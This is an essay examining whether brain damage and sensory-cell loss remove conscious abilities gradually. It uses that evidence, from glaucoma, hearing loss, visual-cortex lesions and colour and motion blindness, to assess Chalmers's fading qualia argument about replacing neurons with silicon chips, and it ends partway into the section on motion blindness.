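# What brain damage and blindness show about whether conscious abilities are lost gradually

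## What is the argument from brain damage to gradual loss?

People lose neurons, the cells that carry and process signals in the brain and sense organs, through head injury, stroke, glaucoma and degenerative disease. Many of them also lose conscious abilities, which are abilities whose use involves experience, such as seeing colour, seeing motion or feeling touch. A lesion, a region of damaged or destroyed nervous tissue, may take away one such ability and leave related ones largely intact. Neurologists have learned much of what they know about the functions of different parts of the brain from patients with lesions.

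Since at least 1980, philosophers of mind have discussed an imaginary operation in which all of a person's neurons are replaced, one by one, with artificial parts. They disagree about what would happen to the person's experience during the operation. Nobody has performed it, and the closest thing anyone has observed is the loss of neurons in people who are injured or ill. If those people lose their conscious abilities gradually, that is some reason to expect the same in the imaginary operation, at least if the artificial parts cannot support experience.

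Whether brain damage removes conscious abilities gradually is a factual question. In graded loss, each small loss of neurons removes at most a small part of an ability. In block loss, a whole ability, or all consciousness, is lost in one step.

### The replacement scenario

In this debate, replacement means putting an artificial part in a neuron's place so that the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before. The idea is part of a dispute over functionalism, roughly the view that a mind depends on what a system's parts do and how they affect one another, whatever they are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) called the scenario relatively familiar and listed earlier discussions by Zenon Pylyshyn and Steven Savitt, both in 1980, Tom Cuda in 1985 and John Searle in 1992.

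The argument was usually directed at Searle, who denied that a "brain simulator", a device in which non-biological hardware plays the functional role of every neuron in a normal human brain, would have conscious states. He argued that it would copy the formal pattern of neuron firings but not the causal properties by which a brain produces intentional states (states that are about something, as a belief is). Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, replied with a story about a man called Fred. Homunculi, tiny imaginary people, take over the work of Fred's neurons over "a trillion or so operations", producing a very long series of Freds, from one who is wholly biological to one wholly staffed by homunculi. Anyone who holds that the man at the start is conscious and the system at the end is not must give some account of the Freds in between.

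### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers built an explicit argument on that demand. He wanted to defend what he calls the principle of organizational invariance. On this principle, anything that matches a conscious being's functional organization in fine enough detail is conscious too, and its experiences feel exactly the same. A description of a functional organization lists components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the previous states of all of them and on inputs from outside. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organization, at a grain fine enough to fix how they are disposed to behave, and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the condition about states, a person's sleeping twin might count as an isomorph of the person awake. Chalmers thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for the brain.

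The argument is a reductio, so it starts by assuming the opponent's view that Robot, a silicon isomorph of some person, has no experience at all. It then sets out a series of cases between the person and Robot. In the first case, a silicon chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers on the chip convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form and convert the result back. In the next case, a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the transducers between the two chips are no longer needed because the chips can exchange digital signals directly. Chips replace more neurons in this way until biological mechanisms play no essential part. (If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, chips replace them as well.) The functional organization and behaviour stay the same throughout.

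Chalmers imagines the person at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans, with a headache, looking at the players' bright red and yellow uniforms. The person at the beginning of the series has all these experiences vividly. Robot, at the other end, makes the same remarks about the uniforms but by assumption experiences nothing. Experience must disappear somewhere along the series, and Chalmers says this could happen in two ways. Experience may dwindle while behaviour and judgement stay the same, which he calls fading qualia ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Or rich experience may vanish at a single replacement step, which he calls suddenly disappearing qualia.

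He spends about a paragraph arguing against sudden disappearance. If one neuron made all the difference, an experimenter could make an entire field of experience blink on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Any particular threshold, such as 50 or 25 percent neural, would be arbitrary. The laws that connect brains with experience would also contain a brute discontinuity unlike anything else in the laws of nature.

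The blinking looks like the weakest of these considerations. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that ordinary experience may come in discrete frames with gaps between them, and that people would not notice the gaps because nobody is "there" during a gap to register it. The appeal to laws of nature is more serious. An obvious objection is that in many physical systems a tiny change has an enormous effect, so the same could happen here. Chalmers replies that the dependence in those systems is still continuous. Intermediate cases exist in which the large quantity takes intermediate values, so the supposed sudden disappearance turns out to be a fading.

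That answer is correct about continuity, but a continuous change can be very steep. Suppose that experience went from rich to absent during the replacement of one neuron, a few molecules at a time. Chalmers could classify this as fading. It would still be a block loss when counted in neurons, and the person would spend almost none of the series in a halfway state. So the continuity of basic laws does not settle how experience would disappear at the scale of neurons, which is where patients' losses occur.

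Chalmers gives a different kind of argument against fading, about someone halfway along the series whom he names Joe. Joe says, as the original person would, that the uniforms he sees are a brilliant red and yellow, but he experiences a tepid pink and a murky brown, with many of the distinctions between shades missing. He experiences the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and the headache he complains of as a mild twinge. On a functional account of judgement, Joe believes the false things he says. He is therefore wrong about nearly everything he experiences, although he is awake, attentive and reasonable, and every process in him runs as well as it did in the original person. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because conscious beings who are neither distracted nor irrational can generally judge their own experience accurately, and he sees no good reason to think that Joe would be an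 exception. He does not count patients who deny their own blindness as exceptions, on the ground that their reasoning is impaired.

Searle had imagined the halfway stage differently, in a version that resembles a clinical case more closely than the other thought experiments do. As silicon chips replace more of his brain, the patient finds his conscious experience shrinking. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going totally blind, but he hears his own voice, now outside his control, report a red object. Searle's patient therefore correctly believes that he is losing his sight but cannot say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support this belief. The surviving neurons are doing exactly what they did before, when they supported other thoughts, such as thoughts about basketball, and Searle is presumably not suggesting that the chips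 have acquired the new belief. Unless beliefs can exist independently of all physical processing, the patient will not form a thought like "I can't see anything."

Mogensen reports an objection from Ned Block to the claim that Joe is free of pathology. Block suggests that Joe's introspective processes are completely misfiring, since they give false results about his experience. Replying that Joe must be healthy because he is functionally identical to a healthy person would beg the question against anyone who thinks that function is not all that matters. Mogensen agrees that the argument has a gap here, though he expects that someone could repair it.

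If neither fading nor sudden disappearance is believable, we must reject the assumption that led to them and conclude that Robot is conscious. Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. An opponent can still accept that Joe is possible, or that consciousness would disappear suddenly, despite the implausibility of either. Mogensen rejects the argument but calls it perhaps the strongest for the view that consciousness does not require any particular material. Mogensen also reports that Chalmers now considers it stronger than his Dancing Qualia argument, in which an experimenter switches a person between a neural circuit and a silicon one. In 1995 Chalmers ranked them the other way round.

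### From patients to replacement

Chalmers asks about empirical possibility, meaning what can happen under the actual laws of nature, as opposed to what a person can imagine without contradiction. Observations of actual brains should therefore bear on his question. Yet his case against sudden disappearance consists of general remarks about laws and thresholds, and it mentions no brain that has lost neurons. A reader who does not share his sense of what is bizarre has little reason to accept it. Clinical evidence could provide a reason, and the argument would run as follows.

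1. When neurons die, people lose conscious abilities in small steps.
2. A part that could not support consciousness would be, for consciousness, like a dead neuron.
3. So replacing neurons with such parts would remove consciousness in small steps.

This is a reconstruction, not the wording of Chalmers, Cuda or Searle. Premise 1 generalises from patients, and premise 2 connects that generalisation to the replacement scenario by analogy. The argument is inductive. Even if both premises are true of every case observed so far, the conclusion is only probable, because replacement would be a new kind of case.

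The argument is also conditional. Statement 3 concerns parts that could not support consciousness, and the argument does not establish whether silicon chips are such parts. If it works, it rules out one of the two ways out of Chalmers's dilemma. An opponent who believes that Robot is blank could no longer say that experience stays rich for most of the series and then stops, because that would contradict what is known about how people lose experience. The opponent would have to accept that experience fades, and would then have to account for Joe.

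This argument improves on a bare appeal to implausibility in two ways. First, it leads to fairly definite predictions. If a surgeon put such chips into the visual cortex, working from one end to the other, the patient's visual experience should disappear patch by patch in the same order, as it would if the surgeon were destroying the tissue. Second, evidence could refute it, unlike a sense that something is bizarre. If patients often kept an ability intact through heavy losses of neurons and then lost all of it at once, premise 1 would be false, and sudden disappearance would have a precedent.

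Someone who agrees with Searle can also welcome the same three statements. If experience shrinks by degrees in people whose neurons die, it is no great surprise that it should shrink by degrees in people whose neurons are replaced by inert substitutes. Chalmers replies that in ordinary cases of fading, functioning changes along with experience. He grants that experience fades when a person falls asleep, and perhaps also along the evolutionary line from people back to trilobites. But the drowsy person does not believe that he is wide awake, and a dog, whose colour experience is poorer than a human being's, also discriminates fewer colours. A patient who loses neurons generally loses function too, whereas Joe loses none. Clinical evidence for graded loss is thus evidence about how experience would be lost if it were lost, and it does not directly support the idea that experience can disappear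 while function stays. Whether that difference also undermines the analogy in premise 2 is a separate question, and probably the most contentious one in the argument.

Premise 1 claims only that no small step takes away much consciousness. Small losses can still add up to a total loss, so the reconstruction is not a version of the old heap puzzle, in which someone removes grains of sand one at a time, insists that a single grain never makes the difference, and concludes that one grain is a heap. Applied to consciousness, that puzzle needs the premise that no small step ever takes anything from conscious to unconscious. Critics have compared Chalmers's own argument to the heap puzzle, but it also lacks this premise and allows that consciousness may run out. There might even be a single neuron whose loss removes the last faint trace of experience. That would not be sudden disappearance in Chalmers's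 sense, because the experience lost at that step is not rich.

### Ways of losing experience gradually

"Gradually" covers at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

A person may lose some of the contents of their consciousness while the rest remain as they were. The textbook example is damage to the primary visual cortex, or V1, the area at the back of the brain where most visual signals first reach the cortex. According to Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, many patients with damage to a small part of V1 have a small blind patch in the visual field (a scotoma), while others who have lost all of V1 on one side are blind in the opposite half of the field (hemianopia). Searle's shrinking area of experience is a loss of contents in this sense.

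Experience may also grow fainter while all its contents remain. This is mainly how Chalmers describes Joe, who still sees uniforms and hears a crowd, but only dimly. Chalmers adds that Joe has lost many distinctions between shades, so in that respect he has fewer contents as well. Fading and loss of contents can occur together, but they don't have to. A patient with a scotoma may see everything outside the blind patch as brightly as ever, and such a patient is no evidence that experience can grow fainter.

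The remaining possibility is that, for part of the series, there is no clear fact about whether experience remains. Mogensen proposes this as an alternative to fading and sudden disappearance. On his account, it is indeterminate whether a person halfway through replacement still has the original vivid experience of the game, but he definitely has no other, such as a dimmer one. This treats consciousness as vague at its edges, much as "heap" is vague. If he is right, Joe is not plainly mistaken about anything, so Chalmers's objection to fading does not apply. The objection does apply if Joe's experience loses some of its contents, since he then claims to see things on his left that he does not experience, or if its contents become fainter, since he then calls a pale pink a bright red.

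According to Mogensen's summary, Nick Bostrom suggests a different possibility, that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen doubts that this helps an opponent of Chalmers much. If the quality stays the same however far the quantity falls, Robot is conscious, and if the quality lasts until the final replacement and then vanishes, experience still disappears suddenly. A clinical test could not easily distinguish a smaller quantity of experience from an unchanged one, at least if the patient's reports and performance are the same in both cases.

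### What counts as a small step

Researchers on consciousness distinguish its level from its content. The level is how conscious a person is, if at all, and ranges from wakefulness through drowsiness and stupor to coma. The content is what the person is conscious of. Somebody with hemianopia has lost half of their visual content but may be fully awake. In a deep coma, the level is so low that there is presumably no content.

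The phrase "small steps" in premise 1 can mislead, because an injury that destroys little brain tissue can have a large effect on consciousness, and one that destroys a lot can leave a person conscious. Scientific American's *The Footprints of Consciousness* reports that even a small injury to parts of the brain stem can cause a profound and lasting loss of consciousness. The brain stem sits at the top of the spinal cord and helps keep the rest of the brain aroused. But a person can remain conscious after losing the whole cerebellum, the large structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, or large parts of both temporal lobes.

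A step can be measured in neurons lost or in ability lost, and premise 1 claims that steps small in neurons are also small in ability. Measuring steps only in ability would make the premise trivial, because any loss of neurons that took away a lot of ability would not count as a small step, while measuring them only in neurons would leave open how much experience is lost with each one. Injuries to the brain stem are a difficulty for the premise if it covers the level of consciousness. Restricting it to contents such as colour and motion would also narrow the conclusion, leaving open what would happen to consciousness as a whole. However, even a small injury to the brain stem kills many neurons, so it does not show that losing one more neuron can end consciousness.

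Let N be the number of neurons that serve some ability, and let A(k) be the amount of the ability left after k of them have died. Loss is gradual if the drop from A(k) to A(k+1) is small compared with A(0) for every value of k. If nothing is left when all N have died, the drops add up to A(0), so the average drop is A(0)/N. With a million neurons, that is a millionth of the ability. But a small average doesn't show that every drop is small. An ability could survive the death of the first 600,000 neurons undiminished and disappear with the next, and the average drop would still be a millionth.

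A stroke kills many neurons at once, so clinicians compare a patient's sight or touch before and after the stroke rather than observing the effect of each neuron's death. These comparisons can still limit how much of an ability one neuron's death could have removed, provided that the ability never improves as neurons die. If a lesion destroys 10,000 neurons and removes 1 percent of an ability, no single neuron's death can have removed more than 1 percent. Small lesions with small effects are therefore far more informative than large lesions with large effects, where the loss may have built up evenly or happened in a single jump.

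The limit holds only for the condition the brain was in at the time. Many abilities have reserve, which is spare capacity that lets them survive the loss of some neurons. Losing a neuron may therefore have no effect while its neighbours are healthy but a large effect once most of them have died. So one mild injury in an otherwise healthy brain cannot show that an ability is lost gradually across the whole range from full ability to none. Showing that would require following a single ability through many stages of damage and estimating, at each stage, how many of its neurons are left and what the person can still experience.

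## How much sight goes with each nerve cell lost in the eye?

Glaucoma, a leading cause of irreversible blindness, gradually kills the neurons that connect the eye to the brain. Eye clinics measure patients' sight year after year, and when patients donate their eyes after death, researchers can count the surviving neurons that served each part of the visual field. Together, these measurements come close to a record of how much sight is lost as neurons die.

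### Ganglion cells and the visual field test

Glaucoma kills neurons called retinal ganglion cells. Light-sensitive cells in the retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye, turn light into electrical signals. Other cells pass these signals to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres run through the optic nerve to the brain. A healthy eye has around 900,000 ganglion cells. Kwon (2024), in *Impact of Glaucomatous Ganglion Cell Damage on Central Visual Function*, explains that ganglion cells also process the signals they carry, partly by comparing the light at the centre of a small patch with the light around it. As a result, the brain mainly receives information about contrast.

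Clinicians measure damage to sight with perimetry, which maps the faintest light a person can see at each tested point of the visual field. The patient looks steadily at a central mark and responds whenever they see a spot of light elsewhere, while the machine varies the spot's brightness. In one common version, the spot is 0.43 degrees across, lasts a fifth of a second, and appears at 54 locations spaced 6 degrees apart.

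Perimeters report sensitivity in decibels (dB), which express how far the machine can dim the spot from its maximum brightness before the patient stops seeing it. If the maximum is Lmax and the faintest visible spot has brightness L, sensitivity is 10 log₁₀(Lmax/L). A patient who sees only the brightest spot scores 0 dB at that location, and one who can just see a spot a thousand times dimmer scores 30 dB. A patient who loses 10 dB needs a spot ten times as bright as before.

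### A worked example

If sensitivity at a location is proportional to the number of ganglion cells serving it, a fall from n₀ to n cells lowers sensitivity by 10 log₁₀(n₀/n) decibels. Losing a tenth of the cells would then lower sensitivity by less than half a decibel, losing half by 3 dB, and losing nine tenths by 10 dB.

The same rule implies that when n cells remain, the death of one more lowers sensitivity by roughly 4.3/n decibels, unless n is very small. That is 0.04 dB with a hundred cells left and a little under half a decibel with ten left. A single death lowers sensitivity by 3 dB only when two cells remain, and by then nearly all the original sensitivity at that location has gone.

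The decibel scale can make a steady loss look like one that speeds up. If sensitivity is proportional to the number of nerve cells, an eye that goes from 900,000 cells to 800,000 loses about 0.5 dB, while one that goes from 200,000 to 100,000 loses 3 dB. Measured as a share of the original sensitivity, the two losses are the same size. A late plunge in decibels therefore does not by itself show that an ability survived most of the damage and then failed all at once.

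### Cell counts and measured sight

Real eyes follow the simple rule only loosely. Researchers counted nerve cells in 17 donated eyes from 13 people with glaucoma, in parts of the retina that matched points in earlier visual field tests, and compared the counts with those from 17 healthy eyes. A 5 dB loss of sensitivity went with a loss of about 25 percent of the cells. Points with clearly abnormal test results had lost 29 percent on average. If sensitivity were proportional to cell number, a 25 percent loss of cells would lower it by only about 1.2 dB, so sight seemed to decline faster than the cells did.

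However, cell counts predicted sensitivity poorly at individual points. Tribble, Vasalauskaite and colleagues (2019), in *Midget retinal ganglion cell dendritic and mitochondrial degeneration is an early feature*, report that cell loss in the earlier work accounted for only 31 percent of the variation in sensitivity. They also criticise the analysis for comparing sensitivity in decibels, a logarithmic scale, with cell counts on a linear scale.

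Harwerth and colleagues used experiments on rhesus monkeys with induced glaucoma to derive a formula relating visual sensitivity to the number of nerve cells, both on a logarithmic scale. *Evaluation of Macular and Retinal Ganglion Cell Count Estimates* gives a version for people. If cell numbers are also in decibels, so that a halving counts as 3 dB, then in the formula sensitivity falls by m decibels for every decibel of cells lost. Here m is 0.9 + 0.054 × 1.32e, where e is the distance in degrees from the point the person is looking at. This makes m about 1.2 at 4.2 degrees and about 2.4 at 21.2 degrees, so halving the cells would lower sensitivity by about 3.6 dB near the centre of vision but more than 7 dB further out.

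The monkey-based model worked moderately well on human patients without any adjustment to its constants. *Visual field defects and retinal ganglion cell losses in patients with glaucoma* (2006) compared predicted with counted cell densities in 437 sets of data. The predictions were nearly right on average and accounted for 39 percent of the variation. Their errors had a standard deviation of 3.22 dB, a factor of about 2.1, so when the model predicted 500 cells, the actual count could easily be 240 or 1,050. The paper concludes that field defects are proportional to neural losses, which seems fair for the overall trend but not for any particular patch of retina.

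Tribble and colleagues tested a different model, called the "hockey stick" because its graph has a shallow part and a steep part. It is based on how the visual system pools light. For very small spots, doubling the area halves the brightness a person needs to see it. Beyond a critical area, making the spot bigger helps less. Kwon reports that in healthy eyes this critical area covers a roughly constant number of ganglion cells, about 14 in one study, anywhere in the visual field. The critical area becomes larger in glaucoma, presumably because the visual system compensates for missing cells by pooling signals more widely.

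The spot in the standard test has a fixed size. While it is larger than the critical area, the hockey stick model predicts a loss of only 2.5 dB for each tenfold reduction in cells. Once the critical area has outgrown the spot, the loss becomes 10 dB for each tenfold reduction, as in the worked example. The models give quite different losses for the same damage:

| Cells lost | Hockey stick, shallow part | Simple proportion | Monkey-based formula, 4.2° from centre | Monkey-based formula, 21.2° from centre |
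|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 dB | 0.5 dB | 0.5 dB | 1.1 dB |
| 25% | 0.3 dB | 1.2 dB | 1.5 dB | 3.0 dB |
| 50% | 0.8 dB | 3.0 dB | 3.6 dB | 7.3 dB |
| 90% | at least 2.5 dB | 10 dB | 12 dB | 24 dB |

Tribble and colleagues checked the hockey stick model by counting cells at all 54 test locations in four eyes from two people with glaucoma and in six control eyes. Cell density was 28 percent lower in the glaucomatous eyes. Sensitivity changed slowly where cells were plentiful, as the model predicts, but dropped more steeply than predicted where they were scarce. Cell density and sensitivity were only weakly correlated across locations, and the maps of cell loss did not look much like the maps of lost sight. These results are suggestive at best, because there were only two patients and their last field tests were 7 to 21 months before death.

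The same study found one reason why the number of surviving ganglion cells might not match the amount of remaining sight. Ganglion cells in the glaucomatous eyes had 69 percent fewer dendritic branches, which receive signals, than those in the control eyes. Only twelve cells were intact enough for this comparison, and some of the damage may have occurred after death. But if the finding is right, ganglion cells deteriorate gradually before they die, so a count of surviving cells includes many that work badly.

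Patients have many intermediate levels of sensitivity, at which they can see a bright spot but not a dimmer one that a healthy person would see. None of these results suggests that a patch of sight generally stays intact and then vanishes when a few more cells are lost. The evidence doesn't rule out small jumps at individual locations, because the models assume smooth curves and the data scatter widely enough around them to hide a jump of several decibels.

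### Undetected loss and no loss

Researchers have cited an early count of nerve cells in six donated eyes to support both the claim that sensitivity starts to decline soon after the first cells die and the claim that 30 to 50 percent of the cells die before perimetry detects a defect. Both could be true, because a loss can begin long before a test can detect it.

Patients' answers vary from test to test even when their eyes have not changed, and Tribble and colleagues note that this variation grows as defects deepen. Suppose, for illustration, that repeated results at one location have a standard deviation of 2 dB. Under the simple rule, losing 10 percent of the cells lowers sensitivity by 0.46 dB. For that drop to be twice the standard error of the difference, a clinic would need about 150 tests before the loss and 150 after. Four tests before and four after would be enough for the 3 dB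 drop that goes with losing half the cells. So finding no change after two or three tests does very little to rule out a small loss.

Healthy people also differ in how many ganglion cells they have, which adds to the problem. *Retinal Ganglion Cell Count Estimates Associated with Early Development of Visual Field* put the average at about 911,000 per healthy eye, with a standard deviation of 142,000. Someone who began one standard deviation above the average could lose 27 percent of their cells and end up only one standard deviation below it. The eye would then look fairly ordinary to a clinician who had no earlier measurement.

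When perimetry first revealed a defect, the eyes in that study averaged about 652,000 nerve cells, 28.4 percent below the healthy average. Individual eyes ranged from 6 to 57 percent below it. These percentages compare each eye with other people's eyes, not with the same eye before the disease, so the range does not show that some people can lose half their cells without any effect on sight. The cell counts are also estimates in living patients, from formulas that combine retinal scans with the perimetry results, so they are not fully independent of the sight they are used to explain.

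Physical signs of damage can appear years before visual field defects do. In *Clinically detectable nerve fiber atrophy precedes the onset of glaucomatous field loss* (1991), researchers took yearly photographs and field tests of 1,344 eyes with raised pressure, and 83 developed field defects. When the defects appeared, the more sensitive of two observers saw damage to the nerve fibre layer, which contains the ganglion cells' fibres, in 88 percent of the readable photographs. Six of ten eyes already had such damage six years earlier. Field defects counted only if they met strict criteria, which must have lengthened the delay.

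*Relationship between visual field loss and contrast threshold elevation in glaucoma* reports a more extreme case. A person with suspected glaucoma had no local field defects before death, but post-mortem counts showed that 63 percent of the ganglion cells were missing in one eye and 44 percent in the other. Under the simple rule, these losses would lower sensitivity by about 4.3 and 2.5 dB. If the cells were missing fairly evenly across the retina, sensitivity could have declined everywhere without producing a local defect.

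More demanding tests do find early losses. Kwon describes work in which people with mild or moderate glaucoma needed about 70 percent more contrast than healthy people to recognise letters, even in central vision. Other patients had more trouble with crowding, the difficulty of recognising an object when others are close to it. At 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, these patients, including those with only mild field defects, needed about 17 percent more space around a target. Pooling signals over a wider area might explain this. It would help a patient detect a faint isolated spot but would also mix a target with its neighbours, so standard perimetry could miss part of the loss.

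### Hair cells and hearing

Experiments on hearing show more clearly how much the choice of test matters. Inner hair cells in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, convert sound into signals for the auditory nerve and connect with more than 90 percent of its fibres. In chinchillas, the cancer drug carboplatin unusually destroys many of these cells and fibres but spares the outer hair cells, which amplify sound within the cochlea. Lobarinas, Salvi and Ding (2013), in *Insensitivity of the Audiogram to Carboplatin Induced Inner hair cell loss*, used the drug to find out how many inner hair cells an animal needs to hear a faint tone.

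Researchers measured chinchillas' hearing thresholds, the faintest tones the animals responded to, before and after treatment, and later counted the surviving hair cells. Salvi, Sun and colleagues (2017) report in *Inner Hair Cell Loss Disrupts Hearing and Cochlear Function* that losses below about 35 percent had almost no effect, losses between 40 and 75 percent raised thresholds gradually, and losses above 80 percent raised them steeply. Lobarinas and colleagues found only small effects in some animals even with losses above 80 percent.

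This looks very different from glaucoma partly because of the decibel scale. In a later experiment that Salvi and colleagues describe, chinchillas lost 60 to 70 percent of their inner hair cells, and their thresholds in quiet rose by 3 to 5 dB. If sensitivity to sound were proportional to the number of hair cells, the expected rise would be 4 to 5.2 dB. So "near-normal hearing" after a heavy loss is roughly consistent with simple proportion. Clinicians generally count human hearing as normal up to a threshold of 20 dB, and under the same rule a person could lose 99 percent of the cells before reaching that threshold. The steep rise in thresholds when more than 80 percent of the cells are lost does not fit this rule.

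The same chinchillas had more difficulty detecting tones against broadband noise, a hiss that covers many frequencies, and their thresholds rose by 6 to 11 dB. With a narrow band of noise centred on 4,000 hertz, thresholds also rose by 10 to 15 dB for tones at much lower frequencies, which the noise should hardly have affected. Testing the animals only in quiet would have missed most of this impairment.

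Salvi and colleagues attribute the good performance in quiet partly to the surviving nerve fibres, which still responded to faint sounds, and partly to compensation in the brain. The auditory nerve's combined response shrank roughly in proportion to the loss of hair cells. In the inferior colliculus, a relay station in the midbrain, the response shrank about half as much. In the auditory cortex, it was 20 to 30 percent larger than normal after small and moderate losses. Inhibition in the cortex appeared to have weakened, so that a faint incoming signal produced a strong response. This compensation is a form of reserve, though whether an ability can fail suddenly once its reserve is used up is a separate question.

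### Losing input and losing consciousness

Ganglion cells and inner hair cells supply the brain with input, so their loss may show how that input shrinks rather than how consciousness does. Someone in a slowly darkening room also loses sight of one thing after another, although no neurons have died and their capacity for visual experience is intact.

Perimetry also measures only whether a person responds to a spot, not how vivid it looks to them. Patients' own descriptions of their sight are separate evidence. A patient who needs a spot ten times as bright as before might then see it faintly or perfectly clearly.

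The replacement scenario is mainly about neurons in the brain, including any that produce experience rather than just provide input to it. Glaucoma doesn't show how losing those neurons would affect experience. Even if visual experience depended on an all-or-nothing process in the cortex, a person could still lose sight gradually as ganglion cells died, because each death would slightly reduce the signals reaching an otherwise normal cortex.

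## How finely can damage to the visual cortex divide sight?

Glaucoma reduces the signals that reach the brain, whereas a stroke or a bullet that damages the visual cortex destroys neurons in the brain itself, which makes it a closer match for the replacement scenario. How close depends on whether those neurons produced visual experience or only sent signals to others that do. Researchers disagree about this. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* describes one view that higher areas construct the space a person sees, and another that this space depends on connections within the early visual cortex.

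### The map in V1

Neighbouring neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so V1 in each hemisphere contains a map of the opposite half of the field. Ribeiro, Benson and Puckett (2025), in *Human retinotopic mapping*, describe its layout. The centre of vision is mapped at the rear tip of the brain, and the edges of the field are mapped further forward, along a deep groove on the inner surface of the hemisphere. The upper bank of the groove serves the lower part of the field, and the lower bank serves the upper part. The centre of vision takes up far more cortex than an equally large area near the edge.

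V1 passes signals on to other areas, some of which specialise. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma* notes that damage to V1 reliably removes every kind of vision from the matching part of the field, while damage further along tends to disrupt particular abilities, such as seeing colour or form. In exceptional cases, damage outside V1 produces a scotoma much like one from V1. According to *Effects of cortical damage on binocular depth perception*, separate regions respond particularly to colour, motion, faces and objects, but depth perception based on the two eyes' different views seems to have no specialised region. Brain damage can therefore divide sight by ability as well as by position in the visual field.

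### War wounds and blind patches

Much of the early evidence for the map came from wounded soldiers. Tatsuji Inouye studied men injured in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 and used the points where a bullet entered and left the skull to work out which parts of the cortex it had damaged. Gordon Holmes and William Lister did similar work in the First World War, partly with X-rays, and published their findings in 1916. They tested the visual fields of over 400 wounded soldiers, according to *Sir Gordon Morgan Holmes (1876–1965)*. The rifle bullets of the time were small and fast, and could pass through the skull without sending shock waves through the brain.

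Holmes tested bedridden men with a hand-held perimeter and used larger instruments as they recovered. *Paton Prize Lecture Winner 2024* reports that in the rare cases when a patient died of infection after these tests, Holmes examined the brain himself and compared the damage with the visual field defects he had recorded. In a 1919 lecture quoted in Hektoen International (2019), he reported that wounds at the back of both occipital lobes destroyed central vision but left peripheral vision intact.

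The size of the blind area depends on how much cortex the lesion destroys and where. Hadid and Lepore (2017), in *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception*, describe losses ranging from a scotoma a few degrees across to a quadrant or half of the visual field. *The representation of the visual field in human striate cortex* (1991) compared brain scans with field defects in patients with clearly defined occipital lesions and found that Holmes's map gave central vision too little cortex. On the paper's revised map, central vision takes up more cortex, so a lesion near the rear tip, where central vision is represented, removes a smaller patch of the field than a lesion of the same area further forward.

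When damage leaves only a small scotoma, the death of any one neuron can't have removed more sight than that. Patients have had small scotomas in many different parts of the visual field, so this limit applies across much of the map in V1. It is therefore very hard to argue that sight in half the field depends on a single V1 neuron, at least while the rest of V1 is healthy.

In some patients, sight in a small patch of the visual field is also only partly lost. *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* (Zihl and Heywood, 2015) lists several studies, including one of missile wounds by Teuber and colleagues in 1960, that found areas where patients were less sensitive to light and had impaired or no colour and form vision, but could still detect a moving target.

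### Colour

Damage to the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes can leave a person able to see shapes but not colour. Neurologists call this cerebral achromatopsia, and it seems to remove one whole kind of experience as a unit.

In 1888, a Swiss ophthalmologist, Verrey, described the first detailed case of colour loss from brain damage. Madame R., a 60-year-old woman, could no longer see colours in the right half of her visual field after a stroke. *The anatomy of cerebral achromatopsia* confirms that damage to one side of the brain generally removes colour from the opposite half of the field. People can therefore lose colour from part of the field, just as they can lose all sight in part of it.

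Patients can also lose only some of their colour vision. Bouvier and Engel (2006), in *Behavioral deficits and cortical damage loci in cerebral achromatopsia*, reviewed 92 published cases. Nearly all the patients had some trouble telling colours apart, but the severity varied greatly. Zihl and Heywood, in *The contribution of single case studies to the neuroscience of vision*, describe the colour loss as incomplete in most cases. They report that 46 patients in the review averaged 582 on a test in which patients arrange coloured chips in order of hue, where higher scores mean more errors. Arranging the chips at random produces a score of about 1,245, so the average patient was badly impaired but still did much better than chance.

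Brain damage can impair colour vision without abolishing it. *Cerebral trauma-induced dyschromatopsia in the left hemifield* describes patients with partial loss as able to distinguish the main hues but not fine shades reliably. *Color discrimination in fixed saturation level of patients with acute traumatic injury* tested people with pale colours after head injuries. Healthy people made between 0 and 4 errors, while four patients with probable damage to the colour pathway made 1, 7, 45 and 52. The group is very small and the researchers inferred which pathway was damaged, but the scores do not divide clearly into "normal" and "colour-blind". Rauscher, Plant and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Non-Opponent Coding of Colour Information in Human Visual Cortex*, described a patient who had selectively lost sensitivity to green.

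These losses are only partly selective. Bouvier and Engel found that almost every patient whose spatial vision had been tested had lost some of it, and that the deficits were never restricted to colour. In a separate series of 83 patients, 88 percent had visual field defects and 72 percent had difficulty recognising familiar faces. The 2026 conference abstract *Cerebral Achromatopsia Secondary to Posterior Cerebral Artery Stroke* describes a 68-year-old man as an exception, since he saw only shades of grey but had a full visual field. However, a full field does not show that his spatial vision was normal, and he also had trouble naming and recognising objects at first.

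At least one patient seems to have lost the experience of colour completely. M.S. was a 22-year-old police cadet when encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, damaged both hemispheres. His score on the hue test was 1,245, the worst of any published case. When he was shown two red patches and a green one of equal brightness, he could not pick out the green one. The two colours looked the same to him, yet he could see the border of a red patch on a green background. He could also see which way a striped pattern moved when the stripes differed only in colour.

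M.S. therefore still used differences in wavelength to see edges and motion. Zihl and Heywood argue that these abilities depend on separate processes rather than on what remains of a damaged colour centre. If they are right, his case is evidence that sight has more separable parts than we have everyday words for. He seems to have had no experience of colour left, so his case gives no evidence that this experience disappears gradually.

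### Motion and patient L.M.

In 1983, Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman, known as L.M., who complained that she could no longer see movement. A haemorrhage had damaged both sides of her brain in 1978, when she was about 41. People and cars seemed to be in one place and then suddenly in another. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, so she had trouble filling a cup. She saw stationary things clearly, and tests of her visual field, acuity, colour vision and object recognition gave normal results. Her condition is now called akinetopsia, or motion blindness.

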